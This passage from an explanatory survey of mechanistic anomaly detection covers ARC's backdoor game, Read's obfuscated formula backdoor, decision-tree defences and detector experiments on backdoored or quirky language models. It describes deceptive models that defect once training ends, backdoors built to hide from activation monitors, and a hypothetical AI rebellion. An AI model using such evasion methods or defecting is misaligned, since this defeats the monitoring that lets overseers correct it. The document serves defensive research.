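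This helps a runtime detector less than it might seem to, because the defender needs labelled triggers and has none while waiting for the first anomaly. The attacker's models were also 82% to 87% accurate on their own training examples under the hard rule, so they had memorised many of the triggers. An attacker who needs only one trigger could use one of those. Kaneko's argument also does not cover attackers who edit the weights, tamper with the randomness of training or optimise the training inputs against a secret key.

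### Attackers who only choose the input

An attacker who can't tamper with the model can still attempt evasion by altering its inputs. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting these altered inputs, known as adversarial examples, is only slightly easier than classifying them correctly, even though a detector can reject an input without knowing what it is.

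Suppose a model with a detector is robust up to a distance $r$, meaning that it labels a clean input correctly and either rejects or correctly labels any altered version within that distance. Tramèr turns this model and detector into a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to $r/2$. If the detector accepts an input, the classifier uses the model's label. Otherwise, the classifier searches within distance $r/2$ for an input that the detector accepts, and uses the model's label for that input.

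The search succeeds because the original clean input is within distance $r/2$. Any input it finds is at most $r$ away from the clean input, so the model must have labelled it correctly. For example, suppose clean cats are at 0 on a line, clean dogs at 10, and the detector rejects everything else. The detector is robust up to a distance of 9. If an attacker moves a cat to 4, the classifier searches from −0.5 to 8.5, which includes the cat at 0 but not the dog at 10. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust up to $r/2$ yields a detector robust up to $r$.

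The search can be too slow to run, so the result doesn't prove that good detectors are impossible, but researchers can use it to judge whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than any yet built. One detector for small photographs was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.9. This implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Stronger attacks later broke some of these detectors.

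The proof covers any detector that can reject inputs, whatever it computes internally, so it applies to both explanation-based and statistical detectors. One of the two exceptions among the 14 used attributions, but its reported results implied a robust accuracy of only about 30%, compared with 55% for the best classifier.

The proof requires a limit on how far the attacker can move the input, and a measure of distance under which two steps never move the input farther than the sum of their lengths. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for a patch stuck onto an image doesn't qualify. The result also concerns only whether the label is right. It doesn't cover a backdoor whose trigger can be any input, or a model that gives an acceptable answer for a new reason.

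### A model that chooses its own moment

ARC applies the game to deceptive alignment by letting $f$ be a fully cooperative model, $f^*$ the deceptive model, $D$ the training distribution, and $x^*$ the clue that training has ended.

Theorem 4.1 seems at first to favour the defender. If the two models often behaved differently during training, training would correct the deceptive one. For example, if a model with a million parameters trained on a million examples and misbehaved on one in a thousand, it would receive about a thousand corrections. ARC therefore expects $\varepsilon$ to be small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension, the condition under which retraining and voting works.

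But the analogy fails because the trigger in the game is random. The attacker has to build a backdoor around $x^*$, an ordinary draw from $D$, whereas a deceptive model uses its own reasoning to pick inputs where defecting seems safe. Retraining protects the defender in the game because a random trigger is unlikely to be connected to the rest of the model's behaviour. If the decision to defect follows from a general way of reasoning, a new model might learn that reasoning from the old model's good behaviour.

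In the earlier example, a model plans to behave well until day 50. The defender trains several new models on its behaviour up to day 40 and runs them on the day 50 input. If they have learned only to be helpful, their outputs differ from the original model's and the defender flags the input. If similar training has given them a similar plan, their outputs all match and the defender accepts the input. ARC thinks retraining would probably have this problem.

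Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that doesn't train new models. It samples functions close to the given one, and a function's probability of being sampled falls exponentially with the number of inputs on which the two disagree. They think this is more promising, but a method that favours simple or general functions might still favour deceptive ones. ARC suggests changing the game instead, for example by letting the attacker choose any trigger that meets some condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

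It is also unclear how relevant Theorem 5.5 is to ordinary training. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) states the objection as "SGD is not a cryptographer" (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to train a network), but hypothesizes that safety training could do what the attacker does without anyone intending it. ARC agrees that training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the construction in the proof, but finds it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense, since people still understand so little of what happens inside one. This looser claim is weaker than the theorem's assumption, because an efficient algorithm might still be able to read a network that people can't.

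Christiano and colleagues expect a detector to transfer better to deceptive alignment if it can recognise the mechanism by which the model concludes that training is over. This mechanism would be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs, so the defender wouldn't need to assume that the trigger is random. They found a defence that uses the mechanism in decision trees, where the path an input takes through the tree reveals the trigger, but had few other examples.

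## Whether ordinary-looking parts can hide an unusual computation

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it examines how a function computes its output on the suspicious input, instead of running the function on other inputs. The most obvious such defence checks that every part of the computation looks typical, but it fails on a formula short enough to work through by hand. A different mechanistic defence provably works for decision trees.

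### A formula in which every gate looks normal

A Boolean formula combines bits, each 0 or 1, using gates. An AND gate, written $xy$, returns 1 if both its inputs are 1. An OR gate, written $x \lor y$, returns 1 if at least one of them is. A gate with two inputs can receive four pairs of bits. A defender could work out how often random inputs to the formula produce each pair at each gate, then flag any input to the formula that gives some gate a very rare pair.

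Thomas Read, whom Christiano and colleagues credit with the example, found a backdoor that passes this check. With four bits, the original function is $f = x_4x_3$ and the backdoored function is

$$f^* = ((x_1 \lor x_4x_2)x_2 \lor x_4x_3)x_3$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$(x_1x_2 \lor x_4x_2 \lor x_4x_3)x_3 = x_1x_2x_3 \lor x_4x_2x_3 \lor x_4x_3 = x_1x_2x_3 \lor x_4x_3$$

The middle term drops out because $x_4x_3$ is 1 whenever $x_4x_2x_3$ is. So $f^*$ returns 1 whenever $f$ does, and also whenever the first three bits are all 1. The two functions differ only at $(1,1,1,0)$, which is the trigger. The formula has six gates, and the trigger gives each of them a common pair:

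| Gate | Pair on the trigger | Share of random inputs with that pair |
|---|---|---|
| $x_4$ AND $x_2$ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| $x_1$ OR the result of the first gate | 1, 0 | 3/8 |
| That result AND $x_2$ | 1, 1 | 3/8 |
| $x_4$ AND $x_3$ | 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| OR of the last two results | 1, 0 | 1/4 |
| That result AND $x_3$ | 1, 1 | 5/16 |

With four bits, the trigger is one input in 16, which isn't rare. But the construction works for any number of bits $n$, with $x_nx_{n-1}$ as the original function. $f^*$ differs from it only when the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1. With 20 bits, that is about one input in a million. Every gate still receives each of its four possible input pairs on at least 1/8 of random inputs, so a detector with a threshold below 1/8 would never flag anything.

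The formula hides the trigger by giving the same bit two possible causes. It works in stages, each passing one bit to the next. If $x_n$ is 1, stage $k$ outputs $x_k$, which is 1 half the time. If $x_n$ is 0, stage $k$ outputs 1 only when $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are all 1. Late in a long formula, a 1 therefore almost always depends on $x_n$ being 1. On the trigger, the 1 comes from an unbroken run of 1s instead, but the next gate receives the same bit in both cases.

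In the backdoor game, the attacker has to work with a random trigger, while Read's trigger is fixed. The randomness gives the defender only limited help, because an attacker can move Read's trigger to any input where exactly one of the last two bits is 1, which is half of all inputs. The attacker does this by negating some of the variables, and swapping $x_n$ and $x_{n-1}$ if necessary.

### The same function in another form

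For $n$ bits, the multiplied-out version of $f^*$ is

$$x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1} \lor x_nx_{n-1}$$

The first term is 1 with probability $1/2^{n-1}$, or about one in 524,000 when $n = 20$. The OR gate that joins the two terms receives a 1 from the first and a 0 from the second only on the trigger. The check that failed on the original formula catches the backdoor in this one, although both formulas compute the same function.

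Whether each part looks typical therefore depends on how the function is divided into parts, and here the attacker chose the division. Le Lan and Dinh made a similar point about probability densities, which change when a defender represents the same data differently.

### Comparing values from different gates

Read's formula evades a check that examines one gate at a time, but a better statistical detector could still catch it. The output and $x_n$ never enter the same gate, so the check never compares them. Comparing them would show that the combination of output 1 and $x_n = 0$ occurs only on the trigger.

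The defender can check every pair of values without knowing in advance which pair matters. With 40 bits, the formula has 114 gates, so there are 154 values including the inputs, and 11,781 pairs. A detector that checks all these pairs and flags any combination with a probability below one in ten million raises a false alarm on less than 0.5% of random inputs. It catches the trigger, which produces a combination with a probability of about one in a trillion.

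It is harder to find out how rare each combination is. Measuring such small probabilities by sampling takes many samples, and calculating them from the formula requires tracking the right correlations. If the defender treats all the gates as independent, the estimated probability that the output is 1 while $x_n$ is 0 is about one in ten. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues described an estimator for Boolean circuits that accepts advice about which correlations to track, but it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

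An attacker who expects a check on pairs can look for a formula in which only combinations of three or more values are unusual. Read's example doesn't show how far an attacker could extend this. The defender can't respond by checking all 154 values together, because they include the input itself, so each of the $2^{40}$ inputs produces a different combination and all of these are equally unlikely. A useful statistic has to ignore most differences between inputs and keep the ones that matter, and the defender can't tell from Read's formula which those are.

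### Finding the right form

Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence for formulas might begin by rewriting the formula. Rewriting Read's formula takes only a few lines of algebra, but multiplying out brackets isn't a general solution, because a product of 20 brackets of the form $(a_i \lor b_i)$ has only 40 variables but expands to more than a million terms.

The defender could look for the shortest equivalent formula instead. With 20 bits, Read's formula mentions variables 55 times, and the shortest version mentions each variable once:

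$$x_{19}(x_{20} \lor x_1x_2\cdots x_{18})$$

This also exposes the backdoor, since $x_1x_2\cdots x_{18}$ is 1 on only about one input in 262,000. *Propositional formula minimization is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete under many-one reductions* (Jaakkola, 2026) treats the shortest equivalent formula as the best completely faithful explanation of a formula's behaviour on all inputs.

Finding a short equivalent formula is hard in general. Buchfuhrer and Umans (2008), in *The Complexity of Boolean Formula Minimization*, proved that deciding whether an equivalent formula of a given length exists is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Computer scientists believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones, which already have no known efficient solution. Someone who guessed the right short formula would still have to show that it agrees with the long one on every input. Jaakkola presents a proof, discovered by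 an AI model, that the result holds under a stricter definition of hardness.

These results concern the worst case, and a defender could also use a longer formula if the trigger stood out in it. For Boolean circuits in general, the obfuscation theorem implies that no efficient method can always find such a form, given its cryptographic assumptions. Formulas are a more restricted class, equivalent to circuits with few layers, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for these. Retraining and voting can't be relied on to provide one, because no efficient algorithm can learn formulas from examples if computing cube roots modulo a large composite number is as hard as cryptographers believe.

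### Counting the questions in a decision tree

A decision tree computes its output by reading one input bit at a time. The value of each bit determines which bit the tree reads next, until it reaches a leaf that contains the output, 0 or 1. The depth of a leaf is the number of different bits the tree reads on the way there. A uniformly random input reaches a particular leaf of depth $d$ with probability $2^{-d}$.

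Theorem 6.1 in the 2024 paper shows that the defender can detect the trigger from this depth alone. Suppose the trigger $x^*$ reaches a leaf of depth $d$ in the original tree $f$ and a leaf of depth $d^*$ in the backdoored tree $f^*$. Any other input that reaches both leaves gets the same two outputs as $x^*$. Since $f$ and $f^*$ disagree at $x^*$, they also disagree on all these inputs.

An input reaches both leaves if it matches $x^*$ on every bit that either path reads. There are at most $d + d^*$ such bits, so a random input matches them all with probability at least $2^{-(d+d^*)}$. But the attacker may change the output on a share of at most $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Therefore

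$$2^{-(d+d^*)} \le \varepsilon, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d + d^* \ge \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

If $\varepsilon = 2^{-40}$, the two depths add up to at least 40. The depth in the original tree is unlikely to be 20 or more. If that tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most $1{,}000 \times 2^{-20}$, which is less than 0.1%. This bound also applies to the trigger, because the trigger is random and the attacker chose $f$ before seeing it. The depth in the backdoored tree is therefore almost certainly more than 20.

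The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more. This rule raises a false alarm on fewer than 0.1% of normal inputs and misses the trigger less than 0.1% of the time. For trees with up to $s$ leaves and a permitted error rate of $\delta$, the general rule is to reject when $2^{-\text{depth}} \le \delta/s$. The proof requires $\varepsilon < \delta^2/s^2$. If the attacker could change one input in a million instead, the argument would guarantee only that one of the depths is about 10, which is the depth every input reaches in a balanced tree of about 1,000 leaves.

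The detector follows one path and doesn't need any samples, so it takes about as long as running the tree once. Known algorithms for learning decision trees generally need the tree's output on a number of inputs at least proportional to the number of bits in each input. The detector also doesn't need to interpret the questions on the path. It compares a single number with a threshold, much as a statistical detector does, but here a proof connects that number to the backdoor.

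A decision tree can't hide Read's backdoor. On the trigger, changing any one of the first $n-1$ bits changes the output of $f^*$ from 1 to 0, so a tree that computes $f^*$ must read all of those bits before it can return 1 on the trigger. With 20 bits, the trigger therefore lies at a depth of at least 19, whereas reading two bits is enough to compute the original function. One such tree for $f^*$ has only 21 leaves, so the attacker can't attribute the depth to the tree's size.

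### Why the proof doesn't carry over to networks

The derivation requires uniform inputs, or at least inputs with independent bits. Suppose bits $a$ and $b$ are each 1 half the time, but both are 1 on only one input in a billion. The original tree returns $a$. The backdoored tree reads $b$ first, returns 0 if it is 1, and otherwise returns $a$. The two trees disagree only when both bits are 1, and on those inputs each tree reads just one bit. A random trigger would almost never be one of these inputs, so this isn't a winning attack in the game. But it shows that a rare disagreement doesn't imply a deep leaf when the bits are dependent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a similar defence might work for other functions that are constant over large regions, perhaps even without uniform inputs.

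A network has no leaves, so the defender would also need a substitute for depth. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) offers a candidate in sufficient reasons, which are sets of input bits that fix the output whatever the other bits are. In a decision tree, the bits tested on the path to a leaf are a sufficient reason, and they are easy to read off. For a ReLU network, even checking whether a given set is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, so no efficient algorithm is known. Finding the smallest such set is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, like finding the shortest formula.

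Even if the defender could find these sets, only the first half of the tree argument would still work. If any two functions $f$ and $f^*$ with uniform inputs rarely disagree, at least one of them must need many bits to fix its output at the trigger. The second half would fail because ordinary outputs may also depend on many bits. For example, a majority vote over 101 bits has no sufficient reason with fewer than 51 bits, so a rule that rejected large sets would reject every input. A model that predicts a picture of the vault from thousands of pixels could easily have the same problem.

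Decision trees are much less transparent when a model combines many of them, as random forests do. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that some kinds of explanation are tractable to compute for a fixed, small number of trees but become harder as the number grows.

The defender could look for small sets of neurons instead of input bits, as in Jenner's search for a subgraph that reproduces a network's trusted behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of this search are also intractable. Finding a set of limited size that reproduces the output on even a single input is NP-hard, and it remains hard when the network has only a few layers.

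Adolfi and colleagues do find efficient algorithms for the more modest goal of finding a set that contains at least one necessary neuron but may also contain neurons that contribute nothing. A few unnecessary neurons would be harmless for many purposes, but they are a greater concern in anomaly detection because the neurons that respond to a trigger also contribute nothing on trusted inputs. If the explanation includes those neurons, it will reproduce the backdoored output as well, and the detector will accept it.

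## What experiments on language models have shown

A language model has billions of weights, so a defender can't check it by hand as they could the six gates of Read's formula. To test detectors on language models, researchers usually plant a second mechanism and measure how reliably each detector flags its use. They can then compare detectors that use raw activations with those that use features closer to the mechanism, such as attributions.

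Two benchmarks from 2023 set the pattern for later experiments. *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering*, by Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, turned the diamond-and-cameras problem into text. Johnston and colleagues describe the benchmark as generated stories with questions about them, each with a true answer and a fallible measurement. In the trusted set, the measurement always matches the true answer, and the task is to recognise false measurements elsewhere.

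The other benchmark was Mallen and colleagues' quirky models, which answer accurately for Alice but follow a fallible rule for Bob. When adding numbers for Bob, they add one to the first digit of the sum, so they answer 36 for 12 + 14. EleutherAI, the research group that built the models, reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for a simple detector fitted to Alice's easy questions and tested on hard ones.

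In that experiment, every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could identify the anomalies by the different name, without using any information about how the model reached its answer.

### Many names for Alice and Bob

Johnston and colleagues tried to close the loophole by using 16 names to stand for Alice and 16 to stand for Bob. They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on arithmetic and on questions about city populations, hemispheres, science, the sentiment of a text and whether one sentence follows from another. The trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, in prompts that used four of the Alice names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used the other 12 names of each kind. On Mistral, the extra names made detection harder or no easier on every task except modular addition.

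Nobody trained these models to hide Bob's rule from a detector. The table gives the AUROC for detectors that combine all layers and use the same score, the local outlier factor, on two kinds of features:

| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attributions | Llama, activations | Llama, attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
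| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Squaring | – | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| Population | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583 | 0.537 |
| Sentence inference | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.410 |
| Average | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.762 | 0.730 |

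Detection was nearly perfect on much of the arithmetic and close to chance on several other tasks. No detector that Johnston and colleagues tried, including many not in the table, worked across all models and tasks.

On Mistral, activations average 0.846 and attributions 0.837 over the nine tasks with results for both. The overall average for attributions is slightly higher than that for activations because it includes squaring, an easy task with no activation result. Activations also did better on Llama.

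Some of Llama's low scores don't count against the detectors. On the hemisphere, science and sentence-inference tasks, Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was probably no second mechanism to find. The paper is inconsistent about sentence inference, listing it among these failures in one place but not in another. Without the three tasks, Llama's averages rise to 0.843 for activations and 0.829 for attributions. Much of the gap between the two models comes from these tasks, though Johnston and colleagues wonder whether models trained on more text are harder to monitor, since Llama is the more capable of the two.

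Population and sentiment are more worrying. Llama did learn Bob's behaviour on both, yet the activation detector scored only 0.581 and 0.488.

### What the detectors were reacting to

Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer. These cases are the closest to ARC's definition of a mechanistic anomaly, because the output is the same as Alice's and only the reason for it differs. On Mistral, the detectors scored at least as well in these cases as when Bob was wrong, so they were not just detecting wrong answers. The activation detector in the table averaged 0.841 when Alice and Bob agreed and 0.807 when they disagreed. The attribution detector averaged 0.844 and 0.840, respectively.

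The detectors may still have been relying on names. Mistral behaved much the same for both groups of names on modular addition, but the activation detector separated the groups almost perfectly. Fine-tuning can lead a model to represent which group a name belongs to, and a detector that picks up this representation would score highly even if the model answered both kinds of prompt the same way. The extra names make this shortcut harder to use but don't remove it.

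The science task shows the opposite problem, where a detector reacts to a harmless change. By accident, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. At one layer of Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.384, so it usually ranked Alice's hard questions as more suspicious than Bob's. The population task had a similar imbalance, but Mistral's activation detector still reached an AUROC of 0.987.

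The detectors' success depended mostly on how far apart the two groups' activations were. Johnston and colleagues measured this by dividing the squared distance between the groups' average activations by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, with science as the main exception. This fits Neyman's concern that a search for outliers can miss mechanisms that don't differ in a simple linear way.

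### What attributions added

Attributions were clearly better than activations in one case, Mistral's sentence-inference task, where they raised the AUROC from 0.513 to 0.957 with the same anomaly score. Bob's rule evidently changed how much the attention heads contributed to the answer, but the activations barely reflected it. On sentiment, switching from activations to attributions lowered the AUROC from 0.658 to 0.432, which is worse than chance.

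EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, an earlier report on the Mistral experiments, found that attribution methods had no consistent advantage over detectors that use only activations, and that combining the two gave no significant gain. The Mahalanobis distance on activations had the highest average of any method that judged inputs one at a time, at 0.871. (The later paper gives 0.816 for the same features and score.) Joining activations and attributions into one list gave 0.850, and averaging their separate scores gave 0.843.

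The results for single tasks suggest why combining attributions with activations didn't help. On sentence inference, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.908 with attributions alone, but 0.468 when the two were joined into one list. A layer has thousands of activations and only a few dozen attention heads, so the activations may have outweighed the attributions. Averaging the separate anomaly scores preserved the good result on sentence inference, but lowered the AUROC on the hemisphere task from 0.988 to 0.851. The defender could do better by using the best feature for each task, but would need labelled anomalies to identify it.

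Some attribution methods had the advantage of depending less on the choice of layer. EleutherAI tried a variant that uses a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the model's answer from the activations at one layer. The detector's features measure how much earlier parts of the network influence the probe. On the population task, the Mahalanobis detector on activations averaged 0.635 with a single layer and reached 1.000 with all layers combined. The probe-based detector averaged 0.932 with a single layer and 0.948 with all of them. A defender who can't tell in advance which layer is informative might prefer the probe-based detector, even though its best result is lower.

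Attributions may have performed weakly overall partly because of which parts of the network the researchers measured. EleutherAI also compared matched prompts that differed only in whether the name was Alice-like or Bob-like. On several tasks, a connection between two late feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, seemed to play a large role in switching between Alice's and Bob's behaviour. Attributions for attention heads could not have revealed that connection. But a detector can't make this comparison, because doing so requires known examples of Bob's behaviour.

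### Sparse features and graphs

EleutherAI hoped that sparse autoencoders would give the detectors better features. If each feature stood for a separate concept, a new mechanism might show up as an unfamiliar combination of concepts, or as a concept that never appeared on the trusted set. Johnston and colleagues later tried this on Llama. Counting new features gave an average AUROC of 0.737, and a simplified Mahalanobis distance on the features gave 0.729, compared with 0.741 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on raw activations.

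This isn't decisive evidence against sparse features, because the researchers trained the autoencoders on the original model rather than on the versions that had learned Bob's rules. The dictionary may therefore have lacked features for whatever fine-tuning added. A defender would have the same problem when using an autoencoder trained on a clean model to inspect a later, backdoored version.

*NeuroTrace* (2026) keeps more of the computation's structure by turning each run of a network into a graph, whose nodes record activations and whose edges record how the weights connect them. Two runs with similar activations could then have different graphs if signals passed between parts differently. The paper presents these graphs as a useful signal for detecting adversarial examples. Each graph describes one run in detail but doesn't explain why the trusted runs produce their outputs, so a detector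 that compares these graphs still tests whether a run looks typical.

### Judging a whole batch

All the averages so far are for detectors given only the trusted set before they score an input. Detectors usually did better when they were also given the unlabelled test questions as a batch. The best score of this kind finds directions in which the test batch varies more than the trusted set. Johnston and colleagues report that this score, applied to activations, averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. EleutherAI applied the same score to attributions and got at most 0.840 on Mistral, so features closer to the mechanism had no advantage with a test batch either.

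These models are a favourable case for batch methods because Bob uses one rule throughout a task, so his answers form a recognisable group. EleutherAI points out that the advantage might disappear if a model had more ways to misbehave than the batch had anomalies, because each anomaly could then be a different type.

### Explaining an output by trusted cases

Among methods that don't look for unusual activations, the strongest results come from Lyons Keenan and colleagues, whose method compares losses under small weight changes. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to answer certain prompts with a fixed hostile sentence. In the simplest version, the trigger was a tag in the prompt. In a more complex one, the model had to infer from a short biography that the user was a software engineer. A third model used the simple trigger and was also trained to keep its activations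 looking normal to a Mahalanobis detector.

The defender had 313 trusted prompts to compare against and another 4,096 normal ones. The four rival detectors all worked on activations and had the same data:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation detectors | Weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
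| Tag, trained to hide from a detector | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The second row may be the most informative, because the Mahalanobis distance barely beat chance on a backdoor that nobody had designed to evade detection. The activation detectors also did worse when the simple backdoor was new. After 1,024 training examples, the model gave the hostile answer to 74% of triggered prompts. At that point, the best activation detector scored 0.834 on the cases where the model behaved as intended, while the weight-change method already scored 0.999. The weight-change method was also nearly perfect with the simple trigger on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B.

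In all these tests, however, the anomalous output was a fixed sentence that a text filter could have caught. The method measures loss on the model's own answer, so it may partly have detected the strange answer rather than how the model produced it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran a better test, in which the outputs look alike, on a quirky arithmetic model that answers only "True" or "False". Given a trusted set of Alice's cases, the method separated Alice's cases from Bob's perfectly. But this test was easier than Johnston and colleagues' because the method had the whole test batch available, the questions were no harder than those in training, and the prompts used the original two names.

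The results on images are more modest. Lyons Keenan and colleagues rated defences on a standard set of backdoored image classifiers. The rating rises as a defence blocks more attacks and falls as the classifier loses accuracy, and a defence that changes nothing gets 0.5. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, their method averaged 0.93 and the best competing method 0.83. At 0.1%, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. For each runtime detector, they chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which a defender without labelled attacks couldn't do.

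They also tested what happens when the trusted set contains some of the anomalies it should exclude. On one image classifier, adding the test images' trigger to 5% of the trusted images lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931 for the simplest version of the method and from 0.997 to 0.878 for another. Adding a different trigger made almost no difference. These results are reassuring for a defender whose trusted set has a few bad cases, although real tampering might affect a different share of the set.

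On Gemma, the method took about 12 seconds per input, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors.

### Anomalies made to evade the detector

Most of these anomalies come from people who were not trying to evade a detector. Even EleutherAI's experiment with adversarial images used images altered to fool a classifier, and didn't test whether an attacker could also fool the detectors. The Mahalanobis distance on activations detected the altered images with an AUROC of about 0.8 for an ordinary classifier. When the classifier had been made robust to such alterations, the same detector did no better than chance, and an attribution detector did only slightly better.

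Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite work by Bailey and colleagues (2024) in which activation monitors failed once inputs or models were optimised against them. The third row of the table above shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The Mahalanobis distance detector's score fell from 0.943 to 0.660 on the model trained to evade that kind of detector.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe their method as invariant to this attack, and its score of 1.000 supports that claim. But the attack targeted activations, which their method doesn't use, and they report no test in which a model learned to make its losses on triggered inputs follow its losses on trusted ones. A detector usually looks more robust if nobody has attacked it, so the gap between 1.000 and 0.660 can't show which method would still work against an attacker who knew about it.

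No published experiment seems to compare a detector built on heuristic arguments with a statistical detector under attack. A fair comparison would follow ARC's rules about who moves first, and the attacker would put equal effort into evading each detector. It would also need anomalies whose outputs look normal, as when Alice and Bob give the same answer, so that neither detector could succeed by flagging a strange output.

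## Whether the normal reason can be told apart from a bad one

In the experiments on language models, researchers decided in advance which mechanism was normal and which was the anomaly. A detector in real use has to infer the distinction from the trusted set and may get it wrong. In the interview with Xu, Filan pointed out that bad behaviour must involve an unusual mechanism, or the detector will miss it, and that unusual mechanisms must usually be bad, or too many alarms will be false. Both assumptions face serious objections.

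### A new defence looks like a new trick

ARC illustrates the problem of false alarms with a causal graph in which the diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops someone who tries, or because a robber tampers with the sensors. In the first two cases, the sensors show a safe diamond because it is safe, while tampering affects the sensors directly.

Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, and the AI then stops its first robber with a defence it has never used before. The detection rule lets the defender drop any mechanism that accounts for very little of the trusted behaviour, so the defender can drop the new defence as easily as the tampering, and the detector flags both. A smaller $\varepsilon$ stopped the false alarms about the guard in the earlier example, but it doesn't help here because the new defence appears in none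 of the trusted cases.

A former ARC researcher gives a more extreme example. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm, which shoots down the robber's nanobots before they leave the vault. No trusted case involved nanobots. He finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this battle but exclude tampering with the cameras.

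He also expects such false alarms to be common, perhaps whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill, while his former colleagues expect them only in more outlandish situations. Without a working detector, it is hard to say who is right.

Statistical detectors have the same problem. They can also raise alarms about changes that don't affect the mechanism, such as the red emergency lighting in the vault.

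### Living with the alarms

One response is to accept the false alarms and have people investigate them. Xu described a procedure in which the defender puts every mechanism from training on an approved list and flags everything else. If a flagged case turns out to be harmless, the defender adds its mechanism to the list. This could be enough to catch a model that turns against its owners, provided the world changes slowly and people have time to examine each case.

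Xu also applied his reasoning about a million trusted cases to false alarms, and suggested their rate should be around one in a million. That rate is true of any single mechanism, but there may be many rare ones. Suppose 100,000 harmless mechanisms each account for one case in a million. After a million trusted cases, about 37% of these mechanisms would not have appeared, and those unseen mechanisms would cause alarms on 3.7% of new inputs.

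There may also be no time to investigate. In Xu's example, a meteor is heading for Earth and people would want the AI to do something unprecedented to deflect it, but an AI might also use the distraction to start a rebellion. A detector that flags both plans doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

ARC thinks the approach could be valuable even with this limitation. A model restricted to familiar mechanisms might still find plans too complicated for people to understand, and flagging unfamiliar cases for more oversight may be acceptable when the concern is deceptive alignment. But ARC says the detector must handle new situations correctly to elicit latent knowledge in general.

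### The normal reason for what?

In ARC's discussion of the proposal, the commenter Vaniver argued that people will typically want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. For example, a new cancer drug can't cure a patient "for the normal reason" if nothing has cured that cancer before. Christiano replied that the patient can be healthy for a new reason, as long as they appear healthy on camera for the normal reason.

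In Xu's version, the diamond should appear on camera for the normal reason but be in the vault for any reason. He first tried to achieve this by limiting what the detector examines. One part of the system chooses an action, another predicts what the cameras will show, and a third decides whether the picture contains a diamond. If the detector ignores how the system chose the action, a new way of planning shouldn't cause an alarm.

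Filan objected that a defender would have to find these parts inside a trained network or build the network with separate parts from the start. Xu conceded that this particular hope wasn't very plausible. The approach also doesn't fully solve the problem, because the consequences of the action may themselves be new. In Filan's example, the devil appears and the AI can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess. The chess game is then part of why the diamond is still there, even if the detector ignores how the AI planned its moves.

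### Using two sensors

ARC doesn't think the problem is fixable with one sensor, because nothing indicates which event on the path to the sensor matters. A second sensor could help. Suppose a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond each report a diamond in about half of the trusted cases. If the two reports were independent, both sensors would report a diamond in about 25% of those cases. Instead, both do in about 50%, because the same diamond causes both reports.

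ARC's proposed rule uses this agreement to locate the point where the causal histories of the two reports meet, which in the graph is the fact that the diamond is safe:

1. Explain why both sensors so often report a diamond together on the trusted set.
2. Consider the sub-explanations that account for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of these joint reports.
3. Keep only those that also account for the camera's report and the plate's report separately on the new input.
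4. Find the one that accounts for the least of the joint report on the new input, and flag the input if it accounts for little.

Suppose the AI builds a wall that stops a robber, and no trusted case involved a wall. The defender can no longer drop the wall from the explanation, because then neither sensor's report would be explained. Once the explanation includes the wall, it also includes a safe diamond. It must also include the link from a safe diamond to the joint report, since that link accounts for nearly all joint reports on the trusted set. The joint report is therefore explained, so the defender does not flag the wall.

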